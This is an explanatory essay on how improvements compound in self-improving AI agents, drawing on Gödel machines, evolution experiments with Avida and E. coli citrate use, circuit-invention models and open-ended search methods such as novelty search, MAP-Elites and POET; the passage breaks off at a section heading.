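# Enabling capabilities, stepping stones and compounding gains in self-improving systems

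## What does it mean for improvements to compound?

A self-improving system is a program that changes itself, or the process that produces its next version, and keeps the changes that help. Most current examples are coding agents, which use a large language model to read, write and run code, and can therefore edit their own code. An agent may make dozens of changes to itself in one run. Some raise its test score immediately, while others add little at first but become useful when later changes build on them. For example, a tool for running tests doesn't fix any bugs itself, but the agent may later rely on it to fix many of them.

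People who say that improvements compound can mean at least three things: that later changes depend on earlier ones, that gains multiply, or that the rate of improvement rises. Either of the first two can be true even if the system improves no faster than it did at the start.

### The improvement loop

A self-improving system works on some tasks and proposes a change to itself based on what went wrong. The change stays only if it passes a test, and the cycle then repeats from the resulting version. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) write the agent at round $t$ as $A_t$. Running it on a task produces a piece of software, a record of what the agent did, and feedback such as test results. An update mechanism uses the record and feedback to propose a candidate $\tilde{A}_{t+1}$. If the candidate passes the test, then $A_{t+1} = \tilde{A}_{t+1}$. Otherwise, the agent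 stays the same and $A_{t+1} = A_t$.

A coding agent that repairs a bug in a program has changed itself only if it carries something from the repair into later work. Zhou and colleagues also want evidence that the retained change helped when the agent used it again, because success on the task that prompted it is weak evidence. By their standard, AlphaEvolve, a system that searches for better algorithms, is solving tasks rather than improving itself, however good the algorithms get.

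An agent has two main parts that can be improved. The base model is the trained language model. The scaffold, which many papers call the harness, is the code around it: prompts, memory, tools, and the control logic that decides what the model sees and when it runs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining the model as slower and more stable, with gains that spread over many tasks, and editing the scaffold as faster and easier to undo. In most experiments with self-modifying coding agents, the agent edits only the scaffold.

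The improver is the part of the system that writes the changes. In some systems it is a separate program. In others, the task agent, which does the scored work, also edits its own code. This makes sense when the tasks are coding tasks, because editing an agent is itself coding. In other domains the two skills may not overlap. *Hyperagents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that becomes better at writing poetry but not necessarily at modifying its own code. A rising task score is therefore direct evidence of a better task agent, but not of a better improver.

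The loop described so far keeps one version at a time. Many systems instead keep an archive of earlier versions and can branch from them again, so the versions form a family tree. A version's lineage is the chain of parents and children that leads to it. When two lineages split from a shared ancestor, a useful tool that later develops in one is missing from the other until the search reinvents or copies it.

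### Dependence, multiplication and a rising rate

Suppose an agent solves 20 of 100 test problems. Change A gives it a tool that runs a project's tests, and change B tells it to keep revising its work until the tests pass. With B alone it still solves 20, because it can't run the tests. With A alone it solves 18, because it spends time running tests and then ignores the results. With both it solves 30, so B's benefit depends on A. If A was added first, a log of the run would record A as a loss of 2 and B as a gain of 12. Those figures are correct, but they make it look as if B alone produced the improvement.

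*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a more realistic case. An agent works on code whose tests are flaky, meaning that they pass or fail partly at random, so it cannot tell a good patch from a bad one. If it writes a diagnostic script in one round, it can use that script in every later round to check patches that it could not check before. This expands the set of edits within its reach, although the base model has not changed. The paper concludes that a fixed base model is not enough reason to expect a system to level off.

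Improvements multiply when the size of each gain is proportional to the level already reached. If ten changes each make a program 10% faster than it was just before, the final speed is $1.1^{10}$, or about 2.6 times the original. If each adds a tenth of the original speed, the final speed is only twice the original. Improvements can multiply without depending on each other, since each speed-up might have worked just as well alone or in any order. But they can keep multiplying only while the quantity has room to grow. A benchmark score stops at 100%, so an agent that began at 50% and gained a tenth of its current score every round would reach the ceiling in the eighth round.

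Compound growth curves upwards on a chart even when the rate of improvement is constant. In the example above, each round makes the program 10% faster, so the first round adds 0.10 to its speed and the tenth adds 0.24. The rate rises only if a round produces a larger percentage improvement than earlier rounds did with the same effort.

| Gain in each of ten rounds | Speed after ten rounds (start = 1) | Improvement over the previous version |
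|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the starting speed | 2.00 | Falls from 10% to about 5% |
| 10% of the current speed | 2.59 | Stays at 10% |
| 10%, then 9%, and so on down to 1% | 1.70 | Falls from 10% to 1% |
| 10%, then 11%, and so on up to 19% | 3.86 | Rises from 10% to 19% |

The gains multiply in every row but the top one, and the rate rises only in the last.

Improvements can also depend on earlier ones without the rate of improvement rising. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives an example in which a machine reads a string of bits that grows by one bit per stage, and at each stage must report whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. From scratch, stage $n$ takes $n + 1$ steps, because the machine has to scan the whole string. If it has kept the previous answer and its place on the tape, it reads the one new bit and finishes in 2 steps. Stage 100 then takes 2 steps instead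 of 101, and the first hundred stages together take 200 instead of 5,150. Each stage depends on the one before and the saving keeps growing, but the number of steps per stage stays at 2.

Sunehag calls this pattern cumulative deepening and states what it would take for the work to become cheaper. Let $D_t$ be the work that stage $t$ needs from scratch and $\Delta_t$ the work that inherited results save. The next stage costs less than the present one exactly when

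$$\Delta_{t+1} - \Delta_t > D_{t+1} - D_t,$$

that is, when the saving grows faster than the difficulty. In the bit-counting example both grow by one step per stage and cancel out.

Sunehag sets a stricter test for a rising rate, called positive recursive gain. The system must have helped to produce its successor, and the successor must make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work. To keep improvements comparable, Sunehag measures each one against the version that produced it, since a fixed score may get easier to reach simply because the system is already closer to it.

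*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports an experiment of roughly this kind. After an improver released a better version of a system, the researchers split the run in two. In one branch the original improver kept working on that version; in the other, a rewritten improver worked on it with the same budget and the same hidden test problems. The original added 4.9 points on average and the rewritten one 7.2. Both branches started from the same system, so the extra 2.3 points come from the improver. These are the project's own figures, and a single split shows only that one round of rewriting produced a better improver. A sustained rise would need each new improver to beat the last. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, finds that systems can retain useful changes and sometimes get better at producing the next ones, but that existing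 studies do not establish reliable acceleration.

Progress per month is a poor guide to whether improvements compound. It can rise because more people and machines are working, or because they share results better, even while each comparable improvement takes more total work than the last. Sunehag cites economic studies that found research effort rising across many industries while the yield per unit of effort fell.

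### Enabling capabilities and stepping stones

Change A in the example above is an enabling capability, meaning that its main value is in making later changes possible or more useful. Economists have a similar idea. Trajtenberg and Bresnahan, in *General Purpose Technologies*, argue that a few technologies, such as the steam engine and the electric motor, may have driven whole eras of growth, in part because innovation in them raised the productivity of research in the industries that used them. Bresnahan calls information technology an enabling technology because much of its value lies in the new uses its buyers invent. The parallel is loose, since a firm chooses what to invent next and a search procedure may be half blind, but in both cases anyone who measures only direct output will undervalue the improvement.

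A stepping stone is an intermediate version, whatever its score, from which the search later reaches a better one. The term comes from work on open-ended search, which keeps producing new and varied results rather than only climbing towards one fixed goal. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman stress that a stepping stone need not resemble what it leads to. For example, the Wright brothers needed an engine for their aeroplane, but nobody invented the first engine with aeroplanes in mind.

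Writers on self-improving agents often use "stepping stone" for both a version of an agent and a capability it carries. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) defines stepping stones as "interesting yet suboptimal solutions or features" that may enable later breakthroughs, but solutions and features behave differently. Suppose version 12 of the example agent acquired the test-running tool and its score fell to 18, then its child, version 13, added the instruction to keep revising and scored 30. Version 12 is the stepping stone, and the tool is the enabling capability it carried. Another lineage could copy the tool without descending from version 12. A version can also be a stepping stone without gaining a new capability, perhaps because it lost an instruction that kept spoiling later edits.

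Each also requires different evidence. The stepping stones behind a good version are its ancestors, so a researcher can find them from a family tree alone. This is easy, but it gives little insight into why the lineage succeeded. To learn whether the tool mattered, a researcher runs an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed. Removing the tool from version 13 lowers the score from 30 to 20, and removing only the instruction lowers it to 18. The two losses add up to 22 points, although the agent gained only 10 in total, because removing either part also removes the value of the other.

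The same method applies to the improver. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a control that keeps the initial improver fixed while the rest of the system keeps improving. If the full system outperforms this control, revising the improver contributed to the gains, though the comparison does not show which piece of acquired knowledge was responsible.

### From proof to testing

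The idea of a runaway rate of improvement is older than the experiments. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

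Good's argument supports one step of improvement: a machine that designs machines better than people do will produce a better machine. An explosion also requires each later step to be about as large, which Good's definition does not guarantee. The philosopher David Chalmers later named the missing premise the proportionality thesis: an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as an open question about returns on reinvestment, namely whether each gain produces enough further gain to keep the process going. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), he had earlier reserved the term "recursive self-improvement" for changes that expand a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on tasks.

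Good offered no mechanism, but Schmidhuber (2003) described a theoretical one in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary problem solver and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, what it knows of the environment, and a utility function that includes the cost of computation. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the code and a proof that making it now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine makes the rewrite, which can replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher. The utility of leaving the code as it is accounts for rewrites the unchanged searcher might find later, so the proof also shows that waiting would be no better.

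In principle, this design handles enabling capabilities well. Schmidhuber says that the proof must account for all the later self-changes for which the present one is "setting the stage". A Gödel machine could therefore accept change A, despite the fall from 20 to 18, if it could prove that the benefit from B would outweigh the loss. But the machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Any consistent axiom system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, and many others would take longer to prove than the machine has.

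Zhang and colleagues argue that it is impossible in practice to prove the benefit of most changes to a real AI system. For example, a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse the agent in another. Their Darwin Gödel Machine drops the proof requirement and instead scores each new version on coding benchmarks.

In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and collaborators had already built learners that tested their own modifications. Their success-story algorithm let a program modify itself and periodically undid the modifications that had not led to faster reward. It measured reward from the time of a modification up to the latest check, so a change could get credit for later changes that it had helped make possible. A benchmark run straight after the edit gives no such credit. If change A adds a tool but scores 18 where its parent scored 20, a loop that keeps only improvements deletes the tool before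 change B can use it.

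## What do evolution experiments show about one change making others possible?

Biologists faced this problem long before anyone built self-modifying agents. An eye needs many parts, and a mutation that supplies one part may do nothing for an animal, or harm it, until the others exist. Darwin proposed that complex organs developed from simpler structures that were already useful, sometimes for a different purpose. Fossils can't show whether a particular early change was necessary, but researchers can test this in bacteria or small computer programs by removing the change and rerunning evolution.

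### Digital organisms and the EQU function

Avida is a software platform in which small programs copy themselves and compete for computing time. Each program is a sequence of instructions drawn from a set of 26. Occasional copying errors make some offspring differ from their parents, and programs that copy themselves faster leave more offspring. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to trace how a complex ability evolved, one mutation at a time.

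The researchers gave a program more computing time if it computed any of nine logic functions on one or two strings of 32 bits. Only one of the 26 instructions, nand, does any logic. It gives 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. To compute most other functions, a program must combine several nands with instructions that move data. A function that needs at least $n$ nands multiplied a program's computing time by $2^n$, so the simplest doubled it. The hardest function, EQU, gives 1 at each position where the two strings have the same bit, and 0 elsewhere. It needs at least five nands, so it multiplied computing time by 32.

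The ancestral program had 50 instructions, could copy itself, and computed no logic function. Lenski and colleagues started 50 populations of 3,600 copies each and let them evolve for roughly 16,000 generations. The logic function EQU evolved in 23 of them. In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and it never evolved, even though these populations tried an average of 21.5 million programs each, compared with 12.2 million in the first 50.

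The populations needed rewards for some simpler functions on the way to EQU, but no particular one was essential. The researchers removed the rewards for one or two of these functions at a time, running ten populations for each of the 36 possible combinations. EQU evolved at least once under every combination, and in 124 of the 360 populations (34%) overall. The rate was 46% in the original setup, but the difference could be due to chance.

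The researchers took the first program that could perform EQU in one population and replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with a blank. Replacing any one of 35 instructions stopped the program from performing EQU. Simpler functions also relied on 22 of those 35. The mutation that produced EQU supplied one instruction, and nearly all the others had appeared earlier in the lineage. Crediting EQU to that mutation alone would be the same mistake as crediting change B with the coding agent's whole gain.

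That lineage took 111 mutational steps to reach EQU. Of these, 45 raised fitness (the expected rate of copying), 48 made no difference to it and 18 lowered it. The mutation at step 110 was among the most harmful, destroying the program's ability to compute NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cutting fitness by more than half. Only two programs ever had this damaged genome, but the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU.

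Lenski and colleagues tested whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation at step 110 or whether that mutation had survived only because a very good one came right after it. When they reversed it in the first EQU program, EQU disappeared, so the harmful mutation was necessary for EQU in that program. Under the reward table, losing NAND halved computing time. The next mutation gained EQU but lost another function, AND, so it multiplied computing time by $32/4 = 8$. Together, the two steps quadrupled the program's computing time.

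In five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation immediately before it was harmful. Reversing that mutation destroyed EQU in three of the five. A loop that keeps only versions better than their parents would have rejected all three mutations. In Avida, a damaged program copies itself more slowly but doesn't disappear at once, so these lineages survived long enough to evolve EQU. Keeping an archive of earlier versions makes such survival depend less on luck.

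Lenski and colleagues anticipate the objection that they rigged the experiment by choosing a complex function that programs could build from simpler, rewarded ones. They answer that evolutionary theory requires exactly this. That is a fair defence of the theory, but because the researchers supplied the intermediate steps, the experiment shows only that such steps work and doesn't show how often real problems have them. The researchers also wrote the rule by which rewards multiply, under which a program that computes all nine functions gets $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) times the computing time. Avida is therefore good evidence that changes depend on each other, but its multiplying gains come from the scoring rule.

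### Citrate and replays from frozen ancestors

In 1988 Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population into fresh medium, where the cells go through about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample of each population, which they can revive later. The medium contains a little glucose for food and, as an additive, about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, because the gene for its citrate transporter, *citT*, stays off.

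Around generation 31,000, cells that could weakly use citrate appeared in one population. Stronger citrate users took over after generation 33,000, and the population grew several-fold. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the other eleven populations had still not evolved the ability after 30 years.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested two explanations for how a bacterial population evolved the ability to use citrate. The ability might have needed one extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or earlier mutations in this population might have made it more likely. The researchers revived frozen cells from different generations and let them evolve again. If earlier mutations mattered, cells from later generations should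 evolve citrate use more often, whereas cells from every generation should have the same tiny chance if a single rare mutation was enough.

Replays started from later generations were more likely to produce citrate users. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports none among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, and none among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones (lines of cells, each grown from a single cell) of the first 15,000 generations. The replays used 270 clones in all, and 13 of them, all from generation 20,000 or later, produced a total of 17 citrate-using mutants.

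The ancestor produced no citrate-using mutants, which sets an upper limit on its rate of mutation to citrate use. If the rate is $r$ per cell, the chance of seeing no mutants among $N$ cells is about $e^{-rN}$, which falls to 5% at $r \approx 3/N$. With 8.4 trillion cells, the limit is about $3.6 \times 10^{-13}$. Later clones had a higher rate, but citrate users remained extremely rare even among their descendants. The population's history had made citrate use more likely to evolve, though still unlikely in any single replay.

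#### Potentiation, actualisation and refinement

Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, sequenced 29 clones from the population and divided the history of the trait into three stages. Potentiation is the build-up of a genetic background in which a single mutation can produce the new ability. Actualisation is the mutation that produces the ability, usually in a weak form, and refinement is the stage that makes it effective.

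Actualisation was the easiest stage to identify. A 2,933-base-pair stretch of DNA had been duplicated, which placed a copy of *citT* behind a promoter (a switch that turns on the gene next to it) that works when oxygen is present. Blount and colleagues built this arrangement into a potentiated clone that couldn't yet use citrate. The clone gained the ability, but only weakly. It took more than 60 hours to begin growing on citrate after the glucose ran out, and then it grew inconsistently. In the main experiment, the next transfer would have come long before that. Even so, the engineered clone had a 1.0% competitive advantage over its parent.

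Refinement came from extra copies of the new arrangement. Citrate users from generations 31,500 to 33,000 carried varying numbers of copies, and one had nine in a row. When the researchers gave the same potentiated clone many copies on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome, it grew about as well on citrate as a clone from generation 33,000. The first ability to use citrate therefore had almost no visible effect, and the population grew sharply about 1,500 generations later.

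Gaining the ability to use citrate did not give the bacteria a metabolism well suited to it. *Genomic and phenotypic evolution of Escherichia coli* describes citrate users that evolved for another 2,500 generations, some of them with citrate as their only food. They adapted quickly, but many cells still died and some populations appeared to become less fit.

#### How the earlier mutations helped

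Potentiation was harder to study because the mutations responsible have no known effect that researchers can screen for. Blount and colleagues instead looked at which part of the population's family tree the successful clones came from. The population had split into several branches, or clades, long before citrate use appeared.

| Branch | Clones replayed | Clones that produced citrate users |
|---|---|---|
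| Early branch, not seen after generation 15,000 | 16 | 0 |
| Clade 1 | 55 | 2 |
| Clade 2 | 97 | 2 |
| Clade 3, where citrate use first evolved | 37 | 8 |

The success rate was 22% in clade 3 and under 3% in clades 1 and 2 combined, a difference that chance would rarely produce ($p = 0.0003$). Blount and colleagues infer at least two potentiating mutations, one that arose before the three clades separated and another that arose in clade 3.

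These mutations could have made the DNA rearrangement more likely to occur, or more useful once it did. The second possibility is a form of epistasis, in which the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. To test for it, the researchers put the plasmid with many copies of the new arrangement into the ancestor and into one clone from each of the three clades. All four could then grow on citrate, but only the clade 3 clone did so quickly and reliably. The new arrangement was therefore much more useful in the genetic background of clade 3, where citrate use had originally evolved.

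The replays also gave evidence against the idea that history had only made one rearrangement easier. In 19 re-evolved citrate users, various mutations had switched on *citT*, including eight duplications that all had different boundaries. Blount and colleagues can't rule out, however, that some earlier mutation made the region generally more prone to rearrange. They also tried to test a promising candidate for a potentiating mutation, in the gene *arcB*, but could not move it between strains.

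Another candidate is a mutation in *gltA*, the gene for an enzyme that makes citrate inside the cell. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* reports that this mutation arose before citrate use and improved growth on acetate, a waste product of other cells. It later helped keep the first weak citrate users from dying out. Darwin had proposed a similar change of function in the evolution of complex organs.

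#### The 2016 challenge

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that citrate use should not have taken so long to evolve in Lenski's experiment. They grew several strains with citrate as the only food, or with a little glucose or glycerol added. In the cultures with added food, they waited a week between transfers instead of a day, which gave a large advantage to any cell that could use citrate after the other food ran out. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, the fastest within about 12 generations. Lenski's ancestral strain produced such mutants in 6 of 12 flasks within nine weeks.

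Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that citrate use evolved rarely in Lenski's experiment because of the experiment's conditions. They also rejected the claim that the citrate users were a new species, since the mutations had only switched on a gene the bacteria already had.

The result does show that the ancestor can evolve citrate use quickly, so tens of thousands of generations of preparation are not always necessary. The transfer schedule probably explains much of the difference. A cell that needs more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate gains little if researchers dilute the flask every day, but has several days to grow if they dilute it every week. Strain also matters. Most of the fastest mutants came from *E. coli* K-12, while Lenski's experiment uses *E. coli* B. *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* points out that *E. coli* B, unlike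 K-12, needs an extra mutation to recover the succinate it loses when it takes in citrate.

But the replays compared early and late cells from the same population, so a difference in conditions between two laboratories can't explain why late cells were more likely to produce citrate users. Later work on the long-term populations suggests why history mattered under Lenski's conditions. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, access to citrate was at first harmful, and became slightly beneficial only after the cells had adapted to feeding on acetate. By then, mutations with large benefits had also become rare, so a weak citrate user was less likely to lose out to a stronger competitor. Leon and colleagues likewise link citrate use to the population keeping its potential to evolve it until competition subsided.

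Part of the disagreement is about the word "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* notes that it can mean either that an event is unlikely or that it depends on another event. Van Hofwegen and colleagues have a strong case against the view that citrate use is inherently rare. But the replays support the claim that the chance of citrate use evolving depended on what had evolved before, which is the claim that matters for enabling changes.

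### Circuits built from earlier circuits

In bacteria and in Avida, a useful mutation stays in the lineage where it arose, whereas human inventors can put any existing component into a new device. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) simulated this kind of invention with logic circuits. Their model usually starts with a single component, a NAND gate, and a list of needs, such as comparing two numbers or adding them. At each step it picks up to twelve components and wires them together at random.

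The model compares each new circuit with the truth table of every need, which gives the correct output for every possible input. It keeps the circuit if it comes closer to some need than any existing circuit, or does the same job with fewer resources. Later circuits can then use it whole as a component. If a better version turns up, the model swaps it into every circuit that contains the old one.

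Within 250,000 steps, the model had produced circuits that add two 4-bit numbers and circuits that test whether two 4-bit numbers are equal. A version with a shorter list of needs, chosen to suit addition, produced an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. Random wiring would almost never find such a circuit directly. A circuit with $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs can have any of

$$(2^m)^{2^n}$$

possible truth tables. An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs and 9 outputs, so its truth table is one of more than $10^{177{,}554}$.

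Arthur and Polak then removed the full adder from the shorter list of needs. A full adder adds two bits and a carried bit, and is a building block for larger adders. Without this intermediate need, the model did not find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. When the full adder was on the list, the model occasionally found the 2-bit adder before it had completed a full adder. This was possible because the listed need led the model to keep partial attempts at the full adder, which were already useful as parts.

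One circuit in the paper shows how a partial success becomes useful. It computed the two higher bits of a 2-bit sum correctly but got the lowest bit wrong. The model kept it because no other circuit came closer to the correct sum, and a later circuit added the parts that corrected the error. In Avida, by contrast, a program received no reward for an answer with even one wrong bit.

Intermediate needs helped only if they had something in common with the target. When Arthur and Polak replaced them with random truth tables of the same size, the model did worse. It also often failed when the final target was a random truth table, because such a target has no repeating pattern to build from. A 4-bit adder, by contrast, repeats much of the structure of a smaller adder.

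The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls everything one step away from what already exists the "adjacent possible". Arthur and Polak, citing Kauffman, use the term "adjacent probable", which suits their model better because a circuit can be one step away and still be too unlikely to turn up. A new component brings more circuits within one step, but it also gives the search more combinations to try. Expanding the library from ten components to a hundred raises the number of possible outcomes of twelve draws from $10^{12}$ to $10^{24}$.

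This is one likely reason the shorter list worked faster. With the general list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find a 4-bit adder. But the general list produced a broader library, which would be more useful to someone who didn't yet know which circuits they wanted.

Most components had few uses, while a few went into many later circuits. Soon after the model found a circuit for OR, it found versions with three, four and five inputs. How much a component was used also depended on the order of discovery. In one run, the model found implication before negation, a simpler function, and used implication heavily in other circuits. That use declined as negation and other simpler components became available. Heavy use of a component therefore doesn't prove that later circuits needed it, since it may only have been the first one available.

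### The shared mechanism and the limits of each design

In each experiment, the search reached a hard result by finding and keeping easier ones first. Suppose a result requires three changes, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt. Getting all three in the same attempt would take an average of $1{,}000^3$, or a billion, attempts, but a search that keeps each change and then looks for the next would take an average of 3,000.

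However, a change usually has to bring some benefit of its own to be kept. In Avida the benefit was a reward for a simpler function, and in the circuit model it was meeting a need on the list. The *gltA* mutation helped bacteria grow on acetate. The harmful mutation at step 110 brought no such benefit, but it had to survive for only one more step.

Keeping changes makes a search faster even if the changes don't affect each other. To show that one change makes another more useful, researchers have to measure the interaction. For two changes A and B, the interaction in test scores is

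$$\varepsilon = f(AB) - f(A) - f(B) + f(0),$$

where $f(0)$ is the score with neither change. It is zero if the two effects simply add up. For the coding agent with the test-running tool, it is $30 - 18 - 20 + 20 = 12$.

The calculation needs versions with neither change, A alone, B alone, and both. A family tree usually lacks the version with B alone, because B was added after A. Lenski and colleagues created the missing version by reversing the step-110 mutation. Blount and colleagues did something similar by putting the citrate plasmid into the ancestor.

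Such a test shows that one change depends on another in a particular genome, not that every route to the same ability needs the same prerequisite. In Avida, most routes to EQU did not include a harmful mutation just before it. But Lenski and colleagues reversed only that last mutation, so they would have missed harmful prerequisites that arose earlier.

Removing intermediate rewards tests the whole route rather than a single change. The 50 failures in Avida are strong evidence that these rewards matter, but they don't prove that EQU is unreachable without them. If each population had a 5% chance of success, there would be about an 8% chance that all 50 failed. Similarly, a million failed steps in the circuit model are little evidence of what a much longer search would find. The model also combines parts at random to meet needs from a list that Arthur and Polak wrote, whereas real inventors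 rarely combine parts at random and may create new needs as they go.

Replay can detect the influence of earlier changes that nobody has identified. This would also make it useful for studying AI agents, because researchers can restart saved versions of them. But replay doesn't reveal which change was responsible, and rare outcomes require many replays. In *E. coli*, replays involving trillions of cells produced only 17 mutants, which were the evidence for potentiation until the genomic study added the plasmid test.

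None of these experiments tested whether the rate of improvement rises, but Blount reports that all twelve long-term bacterial populations gained fitness rapidly in the early generations and then much more slowly. In one of them, the mutations that made citrate use possible were accumulating during that slowdown.

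## Why keep versions that score worse?

With an archive, a low-scoring version doesn't need luck to survive, as the damaged program in Avida did. Storing every version takes few resources, but the main drawback is that attempts to improve a weak version could have gone to the best one. An archive is worthwhile only if low-scoring versions are often enough better starting points than the best-scoring one, and if simpler ways of using the same effort don't work just as well.

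### How a score can mislead

A score is deceptive if it rises along paths that don't reach the goal and falls along the path that does. In the table below, each position is a version of a program, and neighbouring positions are one edit apart. The search starts at position 0.

| Position | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 25 | 28 | 26 | 23 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 22 | 35 | 50 |

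A search that always moves to the best neighbour compares a score of 23 on the left with 18 on the right, and goes left. It climbs to 28, finds lower scores on both sides, and stops after testing six versions.

A search with an archive starts the same way but keeps the version that scored 18. When it runs out of untested versions on the left, it goes back to that version and tests the next four beyond it, which score 15, 22, 35 and 50.

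It takes so few because the left side is short. If each version there had a hundred variants, a search that always returned to its highest-scoring unfinished version would try hundreds of variants before returning to 18. An archive's rule for choosing parents must therefore sometimes pass over high scores, either at random or by favouring versions that differ from the others.

### Novelty search

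Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested a search that rewards difference and ignores the goal. They evolved small neural networks that steer a simulated robot through a maze. The obvious score is how close the robot ends up to the goal. In the hard maze, a dead end lies next to the goal, so networks that drive into it outscore networks that start on the long way round. As *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains, a search that uses this score discards the intermediate networks it needs and often settles in the dead end.

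Novelty search scores a network by how far its behaviour is from behaviour the search has already seen. In the maze, the behaviour is the point where the robot stops. The novelty of a network $x$ is the average distance from its stopping point to the $k$ nearest others, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier ones:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i),$$

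where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest stopping point. A robot that stops somewhere new gets a high score even if it is far from the goal. In the hard maze, the search that scored distance to the goal almost always failed, while novelty search nearly always succeeded. Lehman and Stanley also found an advantage when they evolved controllers for a two-legged walker.

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) repeated the comparison with harder mazes. In the hardest maze, novelty search found a solution in 48 of 100 runs. Distance-based search and a random baseline found none, so novelty search was doing more than trying many networks at random.

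A maze suits novelty search because it has few places to stop. Once robots have stopped in all the easy ones, the only new places are further along the route. In a maze without an outer wall, robots could keep scoring as novel by wandering off into empty space. People also have to choose what counts as different, and the stopping point suited this task well.

### Picbreeder, MAP-Elites and POET

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. It showed a set of images generated by small neural networks, the visitor picked the ones they liked, and the site produced mutated offspring from them. Visitors could publish an image, and anyone could continue from it, so the published images formed a shared archive. The archive eventually included recognisable skulls, butterflies and cars. One car descended from an image of an alien face, and the alien's eyes became the car's wheels.

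Woolley and Stanley took images from the site and tried to evolve them again with an automatic search that rewarded similarity to the originals. Even with 30,000 generations, the results were typically poor. *NOVELEAT*, a later student paper, says they concluded that an objective can lead a search away from more interesting results. The ancestors of the skull image did not look like a skull, so a search that selected for resemblance would have discarded them.

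Resemblance was a bad guide in the experiment. But we can't tell from this result how much of Picbreeder's success came from its archive, because the automatic search also lacked people, who can see that a blurred shape might become a face.

MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015, keeps a variety of versions while still selecting for quality. The user chooses a few features, such as a program's length and running time, and divides their possible values into a grid of cells. The algorithm picks a stored version at random, changes it, and finds the new version's cell. It keeps the new version if the cell is empty or if the new version scores higher than the one already there. A version that scores 18 can therefore survive alongside one that scores 28 if they are in different cells. Mouret and Clune reported that MAP-Elites also tended to find a higher-scoring best version than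 searches that looked only for the highest score.

POET, which Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley introduced in 2019, varies the problems as well as the solutions. It pairs simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses. The program creates new courses by altering old ones, and keeps only those that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each walker trains on its own course, but the program regularly checks whether a walker from another course would do better there and, if so, replaces the current one.

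In one case, a walker on flat ground had settled into a kneeling shuffle. A copy that moved to a course with stumps learned to stand up so it could get over them. When it returned to flat ground, it did better than the original. Direct training on the hardest courses failed, often because the walker learned to stop in front of an obstacle instead of risking a fall. Training on a planned series of courses that gradually built up to the hardest ones failed too.

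Stanley and Lehman conclude from work of this kind that the more ambitious a goal is, the less useful it is as a guide, because the steps towards it are less likely to resemble it. They accept that aiming directly works for modest goals. The experiments support the claim that ambitious goals can mislead, but they don't show how often they do, since the mazes, for instance, were designed to be deceptive.

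### The hindsight objection

People usually identify stepping stones after the search has succeeded. Suppose a run stores 100 versions and the best one has eight ancestors. Those eight are its stepping stones by definition, whether or not the search needed an archive to find the best version. The other 91 used part of the budget, and nobody could have known at the start which versions would become ancestors of the best one.

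A fall in score along the winning lineage is also weak evidence that the archive helped. If each change has a 30% chance of lowering the measured score, a chain of eight changes contains at least one fall with probability $1 - 0.7^8$, or about 94%. Some of these falls may just be benchmark noise. To test this, researchers have to compare whole searches with and without the archive, using the same resources for each.

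Experiments can test whether building on earlier versions beats starting from scratch, or whether keeping weaker versions beats keeping only the best. Since 2025, several groups have tested one of these claims in evolutionary code search, in which a language model writes programs, an automatic test scores them, and the model edits some of those found so far. AlphaEvolve and the open-source systems OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve work this way.

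### Building on earlier versions or starting afresh

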